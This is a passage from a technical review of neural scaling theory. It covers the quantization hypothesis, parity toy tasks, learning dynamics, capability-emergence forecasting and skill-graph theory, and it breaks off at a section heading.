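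On this account, a model learns each quantum suddenly, but there are so many quanta, each affecting so few tokens, that the average loss falls smoothly.

### Missing skills that leave no trace

The model also shows how much a loss curve can hide. Michaud (2026) returned to his theory in *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, and one of his results concerns a network that never learns some of the quanta, however large it becomes. Suppose it misses one in every M, namely numbers M, 2M, 3M and so on. The share of tokens that depend on the missing quanta is

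Σ (jM)^−(1+α)/Z = M^−(1+α) × Σ j^−(1+α)/Z = M^−(1+α)

where j runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last step holds because Z is the sum of all the j^−(1+α). On those tokens the network loses Δ nats for good, so the floor of its loss curve rises by Δ × M^−(1+α). The other quanta still arrive in order. Beyond the n-th quantum, a fraction 1 − 1/M of the list is still learnable, so the part of the loss that can still fall is (1 − 1/M) × Δ × n^−α/(αZ). It has a slightly smaller coefficient but exactly the same exponent.

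If M = 10 and α = 0.35, the network lacks a tenth of all skills, but these matter for only 4.5% of tokens because the network still has the nine most common skills. If each skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on each token where it matters, the floor rises by 0.09 nats. The two published fits to the Chinchilla data give floors that differ by more than that. If M = 1,000, the missing skills matter for about 0.009% of tokens, and the rise is too small to detect.

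A scaling law will fit this network's loss well, and whoever fits it will probably mistake the raised floor for the entropy of the text. A loss that falls exactly as predicted is therefore no evidence that the model has a particular skill. The floor may also be specific to an architecture or a training method. If a new architecture can learn the missing skills, its loss will approach a lower floor, which no one could have predicted from the old curve.

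### Forecasting a skill from its use frequency

Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill would help predict tokens in the training corpus. For example, if a skill helps on one token in 10^10 and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the skill should appear at about 10^13 training tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that run would train a model with 500 billion parameters and take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

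The loss would not show the skill's arrival, since learning it lowers the mean loss by only 10^−10 nats for every nat it saves on the tokens where it helps. The forecast has to come entirely from the frequency and the threshold, and it is very sensitive to both:

| Use frequency | Tokens needed for 1,000 examples | Training compute at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^9 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
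| 1 in 10^10 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 in 10^11 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |

A tenfold error in the frequency shifts the data forecast tenfold and the compute forecast a hundredfold, because developers who follow Chinchilla's ratio enlarge the model in proportion to the data. (In the quantization model, the best number of parameters grows more slowly than the data, and with α = 0.35 the compute forecast shifts by a factor of about 55 instead.) A tenfold error in the threshold has the same effect. If both errors shift the forecast in the same direction, the compute forecast is off by a factor of ten thousand under Chinchilla's ratio.

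It would be hard to estimate a skill's frequency to within a factor of ten. Suppose the skill of converting Hebrew calendar dates to Gregorian ones helps on one token in 10^10. A corpus of 10^13 tokens would contain only 1,000 such tokens, and someone reading passages at random would have to read about 10^11 tokens to find ten. An automatic classifier could search the whole corpus, but if it wrongly flagged one token in a million, it would return ten million false hits along with the thousand true ones. Searching for the names of Hebrew months would narrow things down, but it would also turn up many dates that a model could copy from earlier on the page, where the skill doesn't help.

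The threshold may also vary from skill to skill, although the derivation uses the same τ for all of them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model, where a single feature determines the label, with artificial data whose labels depend on nested rules. A network's learning curve on this data is S-shaped, with its midpoint at about v × m^L examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of rules for each symbol and L the number of levels. With four rules per symbol, going from two levels to five multiplies the examples needed by 64. If real skills resemble this task, a complicated skill could appear much later than a simple one used equally often.

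To forecast how many parameters a model needs to learn a skill, one needs the skill's position in the list as well as its frequency, and the position depends on α. A skill that helps on one token in 10^10 would be about the ten-millionth in the list if α were 0.35, but roughly the 160-millionth if α were 0.083. The number of parameters per skill is also unknown.

Even so, the quantization model is useful for qualitative predictions. It predicts that when a rare skill appears depends on the mixture of training text as well as the total amount. If a developer makes laboratory protocols ten times more common in the corpus, the skills that depend on them should appear with a tenth of the total data.

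### Looking for quanta in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens of mixed text. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers. Across the six smallest models, the mean loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. They excluded the largest model because it did not fit the curve well.

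They then followed the loss on individual tokens from one model size to the next. If every token depended on a single quantum, each of these curves would have one sharp drop. Some did, but more often the loss improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several, as height depends on many genes. If the hypothesis holds, most tokens must be polygenic, which undercuts the derivation's simplifying assumption that each token depends on a single quantum.

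The same distinction could explain why some benchmarks improve steadily and others suddenly. A score rises gradually if the task requires skills spread widely along the list, and jumps if it requires one skill or several close together. To predict the shape of the curve, a forecaster would therefore need to know which skills the task requires and how often each is used.

The team used gradients to look for the quanta themselves. The gradient for a token shows how each parameter would have to change to improve the prediction of that token. If a network uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the passage. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used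 a clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into groups, 400 in the version they illustrate.

Many groups were coherent. In one, the model continued numbered sequences, so the tokens differed but the rule was the same. In another, which Michaud describes in the interview *Eric Michaud on the quantization model of neural scaling*, the model predicted line breaks in text with lines of fixed length, which requires tracking the length of earlier lines. Other groups were not coherent, and in most of them the predicted token was always the same, though usually for a discernible reason.

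The sizes of the groups can be used to test whether use frequencies follow a power law. An exponent of 0.083 for parameters implies that the size of the k-th largest group should be proportional to k^−1.083. Between the 100th and the 1,000th group, the researchers measured a slope of −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, partly because the method gave about −1.1 on an artificial task where the true slope was −1.4.

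The result is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 allows any α between 0.04 and 0.44. That range includes 0.083, the 0.076 that OpenAI reported in 2020, and both estimates of the parameter exponent from the Chinchilla data, so the measurement cannot distinguish between these values. The predicted slope is also uncertain, because the exponent of 0.083 describes the whole mean loss, including its floor. Doubling the exponent to allow for the floor, in line with the refit by Barkeshli and colleagues, would make the predicted slope about −1.17.

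The choice of tokens is also a problem, because the groups contain only tokens that a very small model already predicts almost perfectly, and these contribute little to the mean loss. The theory is about the long tail of skills that the model has yet to learn. The method can't find those skills, because a network that lacks a skill has no mechanism for it that could show up in the gradients. For the same reason, a forecaster could not use the method to measure the frequency of a skill that no existing model has. The grouping also doesn't test whether skills are discrete, because the algorithm puts every token into exactly one group. Michaud said in the interview that he and his colleagues "enforce this discreteness", and added that quanta may not be the right way to think about networks at all.

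### Exponents for parameters and data

The theory makes a sharper prediction about how the two exponents are related. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data must be α/(1+α), with no further constant to adjust. In 2023 this looked fairly promising. The original Chinchilla fit had 0.34 for parameters, which implies 0.25 for data, and the fitted value was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from other studies, but found the evidence too messy to settle the matter.

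The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues agrees less well with the theory than the original fit did. It gave exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the theory predicts 0.26 for data. In his 2026 article, Michaud lists this among the theory's problems. The discrepancy is not small, since ten times as much data cuts the data term of the loss by 45% with an exponent of 0.26 and by 57% with an exponent of 0.37. The theory also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, and in the refit it is larger. The small transformers that Barkeshli and colleagues trained on web text don't meet this requirement either, since their data exponent was about as high as the parameter exponent, or higher.

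One possible defence is that the derivation treats parameters and data as separate limits, while real networks can trade one for the other because a larger network learns more from the same text. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this omission. But if the trade-off can change the exponents by this much, we can infer little about use frequencies from measured exponents.

Results from a different kind of training fit the theory better. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied training in which developers run out of new text and repeat the same text many times. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, usually for 16 to 64 passes. The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for finite parameters and finite data, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same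 amount for small and large models. In these runs, larger models gained more from extra text.

The quantization model explains why. If a small network has no room for rare skills, text that contains more examples of them is of little use to it. Both resources limit a single number, the number of quanta learned. Xu and colleagues turned this into a joint law, based on Michaud's 2026 derivation:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

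Here U is the number of different tokens, as opposed to the total number processed. The expression in brackets is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of quanta learned. The researchers also proposed a variant called SoftQ, with one more constant, ρ, which controls how sharply the model passes from being short of parameters to being short of data:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

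When ρ is 1 this is the plain quanta law, and when ρ is very large, only the scarcer resource matters. They compared both with the Chinchilla formula and with a law that Muennighoff and colleagues had designed for repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They also checked all four on runs that Kim, Kotha and colleagues had published in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026). The table gives the root-mean-square error of each law in nats:

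| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Runs on 400 million tokens, predicted from the rest | Runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The plain quanta law has the fewest constants, yet its error on the researchers' own runs is about half that of the Chinchilla formula. This is probably the best quantitative result for the theory so far. These runs are also a fair test of the derivation for data, which concerns how many examples of a rare skill a fixed body of text contains. Most of the Chinchilla runs, by contrast, did not repeat their text.

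But the fitted constants are a poor guide to the frequencies of skills. SoftQ gives α = 0.14 for the runs by Xu and colleagues and α = 0.59 for those by Kim and colleagues, although both groups used web text from the same collection. If α described the text, the two values should be close. The fitted floors are 0.31 and 2.44 nats, and 0.31 seems too low to be the entropy of web text. A law can predict losses very well even when its constants are poorly determined, because a change in one can make up for a change in another. The joint form is also only one smooth way to connect the two limits, and any theory in which parameters and data limit the same quantity would predict that larger models gain more from extra text. The good fit supports a shared limit, but it doesn't show whether the limited quantity is a number of discrete skills.

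### Are skills really discrete?

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. They concede that treating learning as smooth might be simpler than supposing that most tokens depend on many hidden quanta. They also suggest that skills may depend on one another, in which case the order of learning would not be determined only by how often each skill is used.

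The loss on some tokens drops at a single model size, which is evidence that models learn skills in discrete steps. These drops also count against the argument that emergence is an artefact of the metric, because the loss on one token is already a continuous measure. Smooth curves on longer tasks are consistent with the theory, since a task that draws on many quanta should improve smoothly.

The sharp drops could still be noise. The researchers had one training run for each model size, and they picked their clearest examples from a very large number of tokens. A better test would train many networks of each size with different random seeds. If a skill is all or nothing, each network should either have it or lack it, and size should change only the share of networks that have it. Zhao and colleagues saw such a split in their experiments on addition and exam questions. But in his 2026 article,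 Michaud lists partial progress across random seeds as another problem. Networks that show only part of the improvement are hard to reconcile with an indivisible skill, unless what looks like one skill is several smaller ones.

Michaud accepts that no clean experiment would falsify the quantization hypothesis. If a token's loss curve is sharp, it counts as one quantum, and if it is gradual, it counts as several. Both results fit the hypothesis because there is no independent way to count the quanta behind a token.

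The scaling law can't show whether skills are discrete, because it can also hold when they are learned gradually. Suppose the unlearned part of each skill is a smooth function g of the number of examples the network has seen, D × p_k. The reducible loss is then Δ × Σ p_k × g(D × p_k). When the frequencies follow a power law, increasing the data tenfold has the same effect on g as dividing every skill's rank by a constant, and the sum is again proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)), as long as g does not fall too slowly. In Hutter's model, the expected error on each item falls smoothly in this way.

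A weaker version of the hypothesis therefore explains the loss curve equally well. In this version, predicting text draws on a very large number of skills that vary enormously in usefulness, and a model learns rarer ones with more training, whether or not it learns each all at once. The two versions differ in how much warning forecasters would get. If skills are discrete, tests on smaller models may show no sign of a skill until it appears. If networks learn skills gradually, a sensitive enough test should detect partial progress well before the threshold, and researchers could extrapolate from it.

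## Toy tasks and whether language models learn skills the same way

The quantization model is hard to test on language models because nobody can list the skills in web text or count how often each one helps. Researchers can instead invent a task, choose its skills and their frequencies, and check whether a network learns the skills suddenly and in order of frequency. Small networks largely do, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 have only partly settled whether language models do too.

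### Multitask sparse parity

The best-known task of this kind comes from the paper in which Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and that bit picks the subtask. The other bits are task bits. Every subtask has three hidden positions among them, and the right answer is the parity of the bits at those positions. A small version with three subtasks and eight task bits might look like this:

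| Control bits | Task bits | Hidden positions | Bits at those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

The network receives the control bits and task bits and, during training, the answer, but it has to learn the positions. Finding two of the three doesn't help, because without the third bit the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

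The 2023 experiment used 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, which allow 161,700 different sets of three positions. The frequency of the k-th subtask was proportional to k^−1.4, so α was 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000 examples. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

Their mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of parameters, training examples or training steps. But the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, roughly in order of how frequent the subtasks were. The experiment shows that hundreds of sudden improvements can add up to a smooth scaling law.

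The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts an exponent of α/(1+α), or 0.29, but the researchers measured about 0.45. One reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. Learning time was proportional to frequency^−0.81 instead of frequency^−1, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. That alone would raise the exponent only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the remaining gap, since the loss falls faster when a network has few subtasks left to learn.

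The data exponent was also too high when α was small. Michaud and colleagues think this is because they stopped training when the test loss was lowest, before the network had learned every subtask it could. The number of subtasks learned, including those learned after that point, did grow with the data as predicted. The parameter exponent was below α for small α and above it for large α.

These discrepancies matter for anyone inferring skill frequencies from a loss curve. Someone who saw only the exponent of 0.45 and trusted the formula would conclude that α was 0.82, about twice its true value, even though this task satisfies the theory's assumptions about the data by construction.

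### A model with an exact solution

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly but doesn't derive this from how networks train. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives it for sparse parity. The paper's model starts with the solution to every subtask and only has to learn how much weight to give each one. The weight on the k-th skill, called the skill strength R_k, is the product of two parameters, a_k × b_k, much as a signal in a two-layer network passes through two sets of weights. R_k starts near zero and should reach a target S.

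If a_k and b_k start out equal, gradient descent with learning rate η changes the skill strength at the rate

dR_k/dT = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k)

where T is training time and p_k the frequency of the skill. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) e^(−2η p_k S T))

The delay arises because the model represents each skill as a product of two parameters. Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both barely change while they are small and speed each other up as they grow. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this dynamical feedback. With only one parameter per skill, learning would be fastest at the start, with no delay.

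Suppose every skill starts at 0.1% of its target strength, and one skill is half learned at step 1,000. A skill ten times rarer is half learned at step 10,000. At step 1,000 the rarer skill has already doubled in strength, but only to 0.2% of its target, so an ordinary test would probably not detect it. In this model, a skill that seems to appear suddenly has been growing exponentially before then. A sufficiently precise measurement could forecast when it will appear, but nobody can measure a skill's strength without knowing what the skill is.

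The model reproduces the quantization model's exponents for parameters, data and training time. It also gives an exponent for compute, which Nam and colleagues define as parameters times training time. The best use of compute is to train a model with room for N skills just long enough to learn the N-th, which takes time proportional to N^(1+α). Compute is then proportional to N^(2+α), and since the loss is proportional to N^−α, the compute exponent is α/(2+α). With α = 0.4, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about a third.

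A real network doesn't start with the solutions, so Nam and colleagues added one constant for each resource. They measured the constants on two-layer networks trained on a single skill and used them to predict how networks would learn five skills of unequal frequency:

| Resource | Measured on one skill | Prediction for five skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Learning is 22 times slower than in the solved model | The delay is inversely proportional to frequency |
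| Data | The network needs about 800 examples | A skill is complete once the training set has 800 examples of it |
| Parameters | The network needs about 4 hidden neurons | The k-th skill is complete at 4k neurons |

With the frequencies they used (α = 0.6), a training set needs about 1,350 examples to include 800 of the most common skill, and about 17,700 to include 800 of the rarest. The skills emerged at roughly the predicted times, amounts of data and widths. Michaud and colleagues suggested this forecasting method, which combines frequency with a threshold. It worked here on a small scale, with exactly known frequencies and equally difficult skills, but neither condition holds for text.

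The networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, because each skill was spread over several neurons that learned at different rates. They also gained less than predicted from a handful of examples, so skills appeared more abruptly as the data grew. A network with too few neurons occasionally learned a rare skill instead of a common one, which the quantization hypothesis rules out for a well-trained network. In a small transformer, however, the time at which each of five skills emerged scaled as the predicted power of the skill's rank.

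### Skills that share a network

In the solved model, each skill improves independently of the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that even unrelated skills can affect each other's learning. They trained a two-layer network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. If the network had learned the tasks independently, the rare one should have taken ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and it began to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

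They attribute this to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill, with its small gradient, improves slowly from the start. Adam, the optimiser in this experiment, rescales the steps so that small gradients still produce sizeable changes. An extreme version of this rescaling uses only the sign of each gradient. Until the common skill is learned, its larger gradient determines nearly every sign, so the rare skill hardly improves. Once the common skill is learned, its gradient vanishes and the rare skill improves at full speed.

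They describe both kinds of learning with one equation. If u_i is the part of skill i still unlearned, then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N_0)

The sum is the combined gradient of all unfinished skills, and N_0 stands for training effort that goes to none of them. When N_0 is very large, each skill improves independently, and its learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency. When N_0 is zero and each skill is far more common than the next, the result is the Domino model, in which the network learns skills strictly one after another and each takes the same time.

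The two limits give very different learning times. Suppose α is 0.4 and the most common skill takes 1,000 steps to learn. The hundredth most common skill should then take about 630,000 steps if learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, but only 100,000 in the Domino model. The Domino model also makes the exponent for training steps equal to α, the same as the exponent for parameters. The refitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are closer to this prediction than to the quantization model's.

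But with α = 0.4, the hundredth skill is only 1.4% more common than the next, so the Domino model's assumption about frequencies fails. When the researchers repeated the 500-subtask experiment with four settings of Adam, the exponents for the best settings mostly lay between the two models' predictions. A forecast based on frequency would therefore have to account for the optimiser.

Overlap between skills can also change the exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* includes simulations with more skills than the network has dimensions, so improving one skill can make another worse. Some skills improved and then got worse, and some never rose above chance. With skill frequencies proportional to 1/k, the parameter exponent was about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's, but the quantization model predicts zero.

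Skills can also build on one another. In another experiment, a network had to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The three tasks were equally frequent, but the network began to learn the four-bit task only after mastering both two-bit tasks. When the researchers replaced the four-bit task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later. The network had evidently used the two simpler skills to learn the original four-bit task.

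In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) combine a skill's frequency and its dependence on other skills in one rule, in which the time to learn the skill is proportional to κ/p. Here p is the skill's frequency and κ is its conditional complexity, which is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. They cite a 2025 study by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark as evidence that broad training can provide the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Under this rule, a rare skill may appear early if it needs only one small addition to common ones.

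They tested the rule on parity tasks arranged in trees, where the answer to a "child" task combines a new parity with the answer to its "parent". When the training data contained 1.1 child questions for every parent question, networks learned the parents first. When only the mixture changed, to five child questions for every parent question, networks learned most of the children first, by a direct route that did not use the parent. Forecasting the order would therefore require knowing the frequencies of both the combined skill and its parts.

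### The order in which language models learn

These results would carry over only if language models learned skills in a reproducible order, that order depended on frequency in the same way, and they learned each skill as abruptly as toy models learn a parity. A rule fitted at one scale would also have to hold at larger scales to forecast anything about a larger model.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly tested the order in which language models learn skills in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They wrote 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and the other 38 chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They gave the tasks to copies of ten models saved during training and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models came from four families and had 410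 million to 13 billion parameters.

The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, then changes of case, then grammatical forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. When a task counted as learned at 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Amber and Crystal, two models trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, had a correlation of 0.87.

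The agreement depends on how emergence is defined. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined it as reaching a set fraction of a model's own best score instead of a fixed threshold. They argue that the fixed threshold is better because a weak model can reach most of its own best score and still be unable to do the task. That seems reasonable, but a fixed threshold also puts all the tasks a model never learns together at the end of its list, so two models that fail the same hard tasks will agree partly for that reason.

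Combined tasks emerged no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 comparisons, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. This fits the idea that networks build skills out of other skills, but it isn't strong evidence, because a combined task requires the model to get both parts right. To produce "RUNNING", for example, a model needs both the grammar and the capitals, so the combined task would tend to reach a fixed accuracy later even if the model learned the two parts independently.

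The researchers could also reconstruct the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. The reconstruction explained 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method measures that activity on questions the model already answers correctly, so the reconstruction isn't a forecast.

### Frequency and sharpness

Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each skill is needed in the training text, so their results don't show that frequency determines the shared order. The tasks learned first could be the most common, the easiest or both.

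Minniti and colleagues studied the effect of frequency using much simpler data than natural text. Among 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, the network tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. They then trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers in words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", and used its gradients to separate what it had learned into reusable units. Units that appeared later tended to help on fewer examples and to involve changes to more of the network, as the κ/p rule predicts. But this network learned from 300 numbers that follow a short list of rules, and the researchers say they have not tested the theory on natural language or large models.

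Parity tasks cannot settle whether language models learn skills abruptly, because a parity has no partial answer to learn first. The child tasks that Minniti and colleagues built do have one, because they are polygenic, meaning they depend on several skills. Each task combines two bits with NAND, which gives 0 only if both bits are 1. A network that knows only one bit is certain of the answer half the time and guesses the other half, so its loss should pause at half a bit. In the task Minniti and colleagues illustrate, the loss paused there, then dropped to zero when the network learned the other bit.

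In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such steps in language models by splitting changes in the loss by token and by direction of parameter movement. They divided each change in the parameters into movements along a few dozen directions. The effect of one movement on a token's loss is roughly the distance moved times the slope of the loss in that direction, with a correction for curvature. They then grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

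They tried the method on a model with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens and units, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a digit. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When the loss was split by direction, this rose to 97%. About 36% of the groups from the split loss improved most after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did.

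In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched points of grammar, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them. This supports the view that a smooth loss curve hides separate improvements in language models, as it does in parity networks. It is weaker evidence that the improvements are all-or-nothing, because the researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when the curve accelerates most, and a gradual curve also has such a moment. For each direction, they also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average more than half of the Wikipedia tokens.

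### Changing the scale

The correlations reported by Liu and colleagues also give an idea of how well the order of learning survives a change of model size:

| Models compared | Parameters | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 | 7 billion and 7 billion | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 and Crystal | 7 billion and 7 billion | 0.92 |
| Pythia and Pythia | 410 million and 12 billion | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2 and OLMo-2 | 1 billion and 13 billion | 0.72 |
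| Pythia and OLMo-2 | 410 million and 13 billion | 0.64 |

Models of the same size from different families agreed better than small and large models from the same family. This is a problem for forecasting, which has to use small models to predict large ones. Part of the disagreement probably arises because small models never learn some of the tasks. A correlation of 0.72 is still far from chance, so a small model is useful for predicting which simple skills a larger one will learn early, but much less useful for predicting exactly when it will learn a particular skill.

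Timing is easier to forecast once training is under way. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecast when transformers would develop induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed the same token earlier. Transformers usually first develop a simpler attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, about 975 steps after the previous-token head passed a set strength. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

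Howe then predicted that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published the prediction before training new networks. It was right for all 10 seeds with a slightly wider network and rarer repetition, and for 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule, with induction emerging at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, fitted the earlier runs and was right for all 5 new runs at another learning rate.

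The study also checked for false alarms, using networks that could not learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the first language, none of these networks set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, and there the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required early signs of copying in the network's output.

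These are real forecasts with stated margins of error, which is rare in research on emergence. But they cover only one capability, which has a known precursor, in two-layer networks that Howe trained on a single consumer graphics card. The precursor also came before induction in public models of up to about a billion parameters, but Howe could not test the forecasts for individual seeds because each configuration had only one training run. The warning comes about five-sixths of the way to the capability, so it could help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

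## Skill graphs: from falling loss to combinations of skills

In the simplest version of the quantization model, each token depends on a single skill, but understanding a real sentence usually takes several at once. Arora and Goyal based their theory on this observation. They work out what a fall in reducible loss implies for individual skills and for combinations of skills, without needing a list of the skills or an account of how training works. The resulting guarantee covers most skills but doesn't identify which ones.

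### Passages, skills and questions

In the theory, text consists of an enormous number of passages, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. An unknown process produces each passage by drawing k skills at random and converting them into text that requires all of those skills to understand. The skill graph connects each passage to its k skills.

Adding multiple-choice questions to the passage tests whether a model understands it. Arora and Goyal borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." One question might be "Who feared violence?" Human readers have no doubt about the answer, so if a model gives each group a probability of one half, all of its loss on the question (ln 2, or 0.69 nats) is reducible.

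A model's competence at a skill is the fraction of passages requiring that skill for which it answers the questions correctly. Competence can therefore be partial, unlike a quantum, which a model either has or lacks. A wrong answer counts against all k skills in the passage, even if the model failed at only one, so the measure tends to underestimate competence.

The central assumption is that the average loss on these questions tracks the reducible loss to within a small factor, such as 1.1. The argument is that a model that misreads "they" will often predict the neighbouring text badly too. Arora and Goyal also prove that if the reducible loss at some word is ε, there is a two-way question about that word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). This proof only weakly supports the assumption, because the question is artificial (it asks which of two long lists contains the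 next word) and the limit shrinks much more slowly than ε does, so that it is still 20% when ε = 0.02.

A model can also reduce its loss in ways that have little to do with understanding, such as predicting commas better. In the theory, the questions can differ from model to model, so competence is not a score on a fixed benchmark.

### How far errors can concentrate

Suppose a model fails a passage when its total loss on that passage's questions is at least 1/2. If its average loss per passage is δ, it fails at most a fraction 2δ of passages. Let θ = 5% be the fraction it fails.

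If all skills are equally common, the average error rate over skills is also 5%. But this average is little guide to the error rate on any particular skill, because the failures could be anywhere in the graph. The model trained on text from the same graph, so its failures may depend on the graph's structure in ways that nobody understands. If there are 10,000 skills and each passage needs eight, about 5% of passages need at least one skill from any given set of 64. A model that failed exactly those passages would have no competence at those 64 skills, but its average error rate would still be about 5%.

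Random links limit this kind of damage. A passage that needs one of the 64 skills also needs seven others, drawn at random, so failures aimed at a few skills spill over onto many more. The theorem makes this precise. Let α be the fraction of skills allowed as exceptions, and β a multiple of the average error rate. However the failures are placed, at least a fraction 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

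H(θ) < kθ × [αβ log₂ β + (1 − αβ) log₂((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))]

where H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). (This is the paper's inequality, rearranged.)

The proof works by counting the sets of passages that the model could fail. With N passages, there are about 2^(N × H(θ)) such sets. For any one set, the probability that a given fraction α of the skills receives a share αβ of the links from failed passages is about 2^(−N × the right-hand side). If the right-hand side is larger than H(θ), the expected number of sets for which this happens is close to zero, so a random graph almost certainly contains none. The proof requires far more passages than skills.

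To work through one case, take k = 8, θ = 0.05, α = 0.1 and β = 5:

- The left-hand side is H(0.05) = 0.286.
- Since αβ is 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 5 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) = 1.161 − 0.424 = 0.737.
- The right-hand side is 8 × 0.05 × 0.737 = 0.295.

The inequality holds, so at least 90% of skills have an error rate of at most 25%, or a competence of at least 75%. With an average error rate of 5%, simple counting shows only that at most a fifth of skills can have an error rate of 25% or more. The theorem lowers that limit to a tenth.

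The guarantee improves when passages need more skills. With 16 skills per passage instead of eight, 90% of skills have a competence of at least 82%. Arora and Goyal conclude that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text at the same loss. Practitioners believe this too, but Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had tested it.

Real models may be too far from perfect for the theorem to guarantee much. If each passage has one question and the central assumption holds literally, Chinchilla, with a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, could fail up to half of all passages. For k = 8, the inequality then guarantees nothing about 90% of skills. The refitted figure of 0.16 nats gives the same result.

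### From single skills to pairs and fours

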